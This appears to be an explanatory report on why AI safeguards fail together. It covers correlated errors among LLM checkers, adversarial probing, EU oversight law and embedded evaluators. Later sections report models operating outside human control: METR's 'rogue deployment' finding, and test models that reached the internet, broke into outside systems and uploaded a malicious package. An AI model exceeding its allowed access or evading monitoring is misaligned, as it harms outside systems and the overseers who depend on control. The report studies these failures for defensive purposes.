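A serious objection to applying ordinary accident statistics to AI is that an adversary could deliberately create the conditions in which otherwise unrelated safeguards fail together. Unlike a physical hazard such as a slippery rail, a person who wants to misuse an AI system searches for weaknesses, and a capable AI system with harmful goals might do so too.

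Suppose two safeguards each miss one harmful request in 100, and their errors are independent. A harmful request gets past both one time in 10,000. But someone who makes 10,000 different attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Dung and Mai's analysis is still useful against an adversary. Unless two safeguards share a failure mode, the adversary has to exploit two weaknesses at once instead of one, which should take more attempts and give people more chances to notice. In the example, a third independent safeguard would cut the adversary's chance of success from 63% to about 1%. But just multiplying the failure rates that safeguards show in ordinary use does not give the risk from an adversary. The same problem applies to guards at nuclear sites, which is why mock attacks test them better than records of nights without incident.

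### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Many AI safeguards consist of one language model checking another. If both make the same mistake, their outputs agree. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) points out that such a failure looks like successful corroboration.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this overlap is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports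 the same trend and finds that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

A model from a different company may still make the same errors as the model it checks. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how much diversity helps. The researchers paired 15 openly available models, read each model's verdicts from its internal activity, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. Pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared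 with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

The formula for the joint miss rate explains why diversity made so little difference. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims will get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate instead lowers it to 4.2%. A developer choosing a checker should therefore care about its accuracy at least as much as about who made it.

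Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model two statements, exactly one of which was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept only the false statement, so it is least informative about models that rarely contradict themselves.

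### More models, few extra votes

Developers might hope to solve the problem by adding more checkers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is only about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

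All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

Voting can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on 14.1% the vote was wrong even though at least one model had answered correctly.

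The correlation between pairs of checkers does not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checkers are each wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time. All three might then be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a few mistakes in the answer key would change the result. But the study gives developers a reason to count joint failures directly, at least where they know the correct answers.

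### Is it monoculture, or are some questions just hard?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge the idea that models agree suspiciously often. Two unrelated models may fail on the same question because it is difficult. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed less often than expected.

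However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models in a comparison share a weakness, the affected questions look hard and the similarity is hidden. OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when analysed alone, but their similarity became visible when the researchers added models from other companies. They conclude that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the analyst chooses to compare.

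If every checker misses a hazard, it is equally dangerous whether it was hard to detect or the checkers had learned from similar data. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A model with different training may catch a hazard that the others miss because of their similar training. If the hazard is hard for every model to detect, developers need another kind of evidence, such as running a piece of code instead of asking a second model to read it.

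People may be a better source of diversity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override the output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. This reverses the roles in conditional compensation, because a person steps in when a machine goes wrong.

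The law also requires a double check in one case, when a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate. Where the rule applies, its effect will depend on whether the second person actually checks the match independently. Nurses in Sydney, for example, independently checked only 1% of the doses that required it.

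None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses, including hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The stated reason was that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing AI systems were late. Systems on the market by those dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

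Regulators may then find it difficult to tell whether the oversight works. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, notes that regulators can check whether a company appointed and trained an overseer, but can't easily check whether that person could catch an error. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the law concentrates on AI providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still approve nearly every case if they have only thirty seconds for each.

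Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot really do so. Companies could test whether overseers are able to prevent harm by planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch, as researchers did with nurses.

### When do people and AI judge better together?

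Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, catching its individual errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. In Kenya, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors than clinicians without it, but the trials did not test the AI alone, so they do not show that the third goal was met.

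Shi and colleagues found that people could in principle correct many of the model's errors, but on 15.5% of questions the model was right and the people were wrong. So a rule that replaces some of the model's answers with people's can help only if it selects cases where people are more likely than the model to be right. The possible gain also shrinks as the model improves. If a model is right 95% of the time, even perfect human corrections can add only five percentage points.

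The researchers tested two kinds of help. In one, people saw three suggested answers. In the other, a model divided the question into parts, suggested answers where it had high confidence, and left the rest to the person. Both raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on a set of questions about bias and fairness, but showing three answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions.

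In one set of tasks for AI agents, people working alone correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2% when they saw three suggested answers and to 84.9% when the task was divided. With help, they judged safe plans more accurately, so they made fewer false interventions but missed more unsafe plans. This is a bad trade-off if an unsafe plan could do great harm.

One reason may be that people who picked from the model's list of suggestions rarely chose the right answer when the model's first choice was wrong. Even when another suggestion was right, they chose it only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another, although they could not see the ranking. Dividing the task often left people little to contribute. On one set of questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts.

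These raters were recruited through an online service, so specialists might do better. The comparison between groups also wasn't a controlled experiment on the effect of assistance. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a person and an AI will together have the low miss rate in Radpour's calculation.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside organisations can check things that a person reviewing individual outputs cannot, such as whether a company has underestimated the risks of its own research. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it more non-public information and editorial independence than evaluators had received before. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments",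 in which agents operate outside human control, but could not make them highly resistant to security and monitoring.

Evaluators have since gained more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

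In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, and judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

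This is encouraging evidence that a second organisation can reach a different conclusion and publish it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR also works at both companies, so a weakness in its methods could affect both checks.

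These evaluators have no legal power to stop a company. Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the publication Transformer. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026.

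### A simulation connected to the internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

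Two safeguards should have prevented this. The test environment should have been isolated, and the models' training should have made them stop when they saw signs that the systems were real. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted these signs and pursued their tasks recklessly, which it considered misaligned behaviour. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in these four cases.

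The isolation and the model's restraint were not independent safeguards. Telling a model that nothing is real gives it less reason for restraint, which is safe only while the isolation works. When the isolation failed, the model's restraint was therefore less likely to compensate. Something similar happened at Minot, where crews who believed the missiles carried dummy payloads treated the checks as a formality.

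Other developers have had the same problem as Anthropic. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions. METR has published a brief investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This resembles the work of an accident investigation agency, but METR has no comparable legal powers.

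A separate device could block every connection from a test to the outside, whatever the testers had told the model. Detecting an outside connection would be much simpler than deciding whether a model had good intentions. Testers would still have to check the device by attempting a harmless outside connection from the test environment itself. At Talerddig, staff missed the fault in the sander because they tested it through a different circuit.

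### How does AI compare with aircraft and reactors?

Aviation and nuclear engineers know much more than AI developers about how often their systems fail. Investigators of the Qantas accident could compare one known case with 28 million flight hours, and nuclear engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves break. The studies of language models mostly measure errors on selected questions, and those errors do not show how often a system in everyday use will cause serious harm.

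Tests can reduce this uncertainty, but only to a point. If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 successful tests, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, a system handling a million requests a day would fail about 300 times a day. Software is cheaper to test than aircraft, so developers can run far more tests, but the results apply only to requests like those they tested.

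Independent checking is imperfect in older industries too, as Fukushima and the 737 MAX showed. But aircraft designers can use sensors that work on different physical principles, while AI developers often check one language model with another that makes many of the same mistakes. Official accident investigators can also investigate without a manufacturer's invitation, whereas embedded evaluators work under terms they negotiate with the AI companies.

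The greatest difference may be how quickly the system being checked changes. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, but even there an unnoticed change can undermine a safety assessment, as when key FAA engineers did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. AI developers release new models much more often, and some AI agents can change their behaviour after release as they store memories and adapt to results. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

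Nannini and colleagues advise developers to begin by listing every external action an agent can take, every system it connects to and everyone it affects. Such a list would also help engineers apply runtime assurance to AI, by showing which actions a separate device needs to check. The device could limit payments, protect records from deletion or keep an agent inside a test network, and it could stay the same when the model changes. This works only for limits that engineers can define precisely. They can calculate a car's stopping distance, for example, but have no formula for telling good medical advice from bad. For such judgements, developers still depend on people and models to catch errors, and they have rarely measured how often all of these checks miss the same error in real use.
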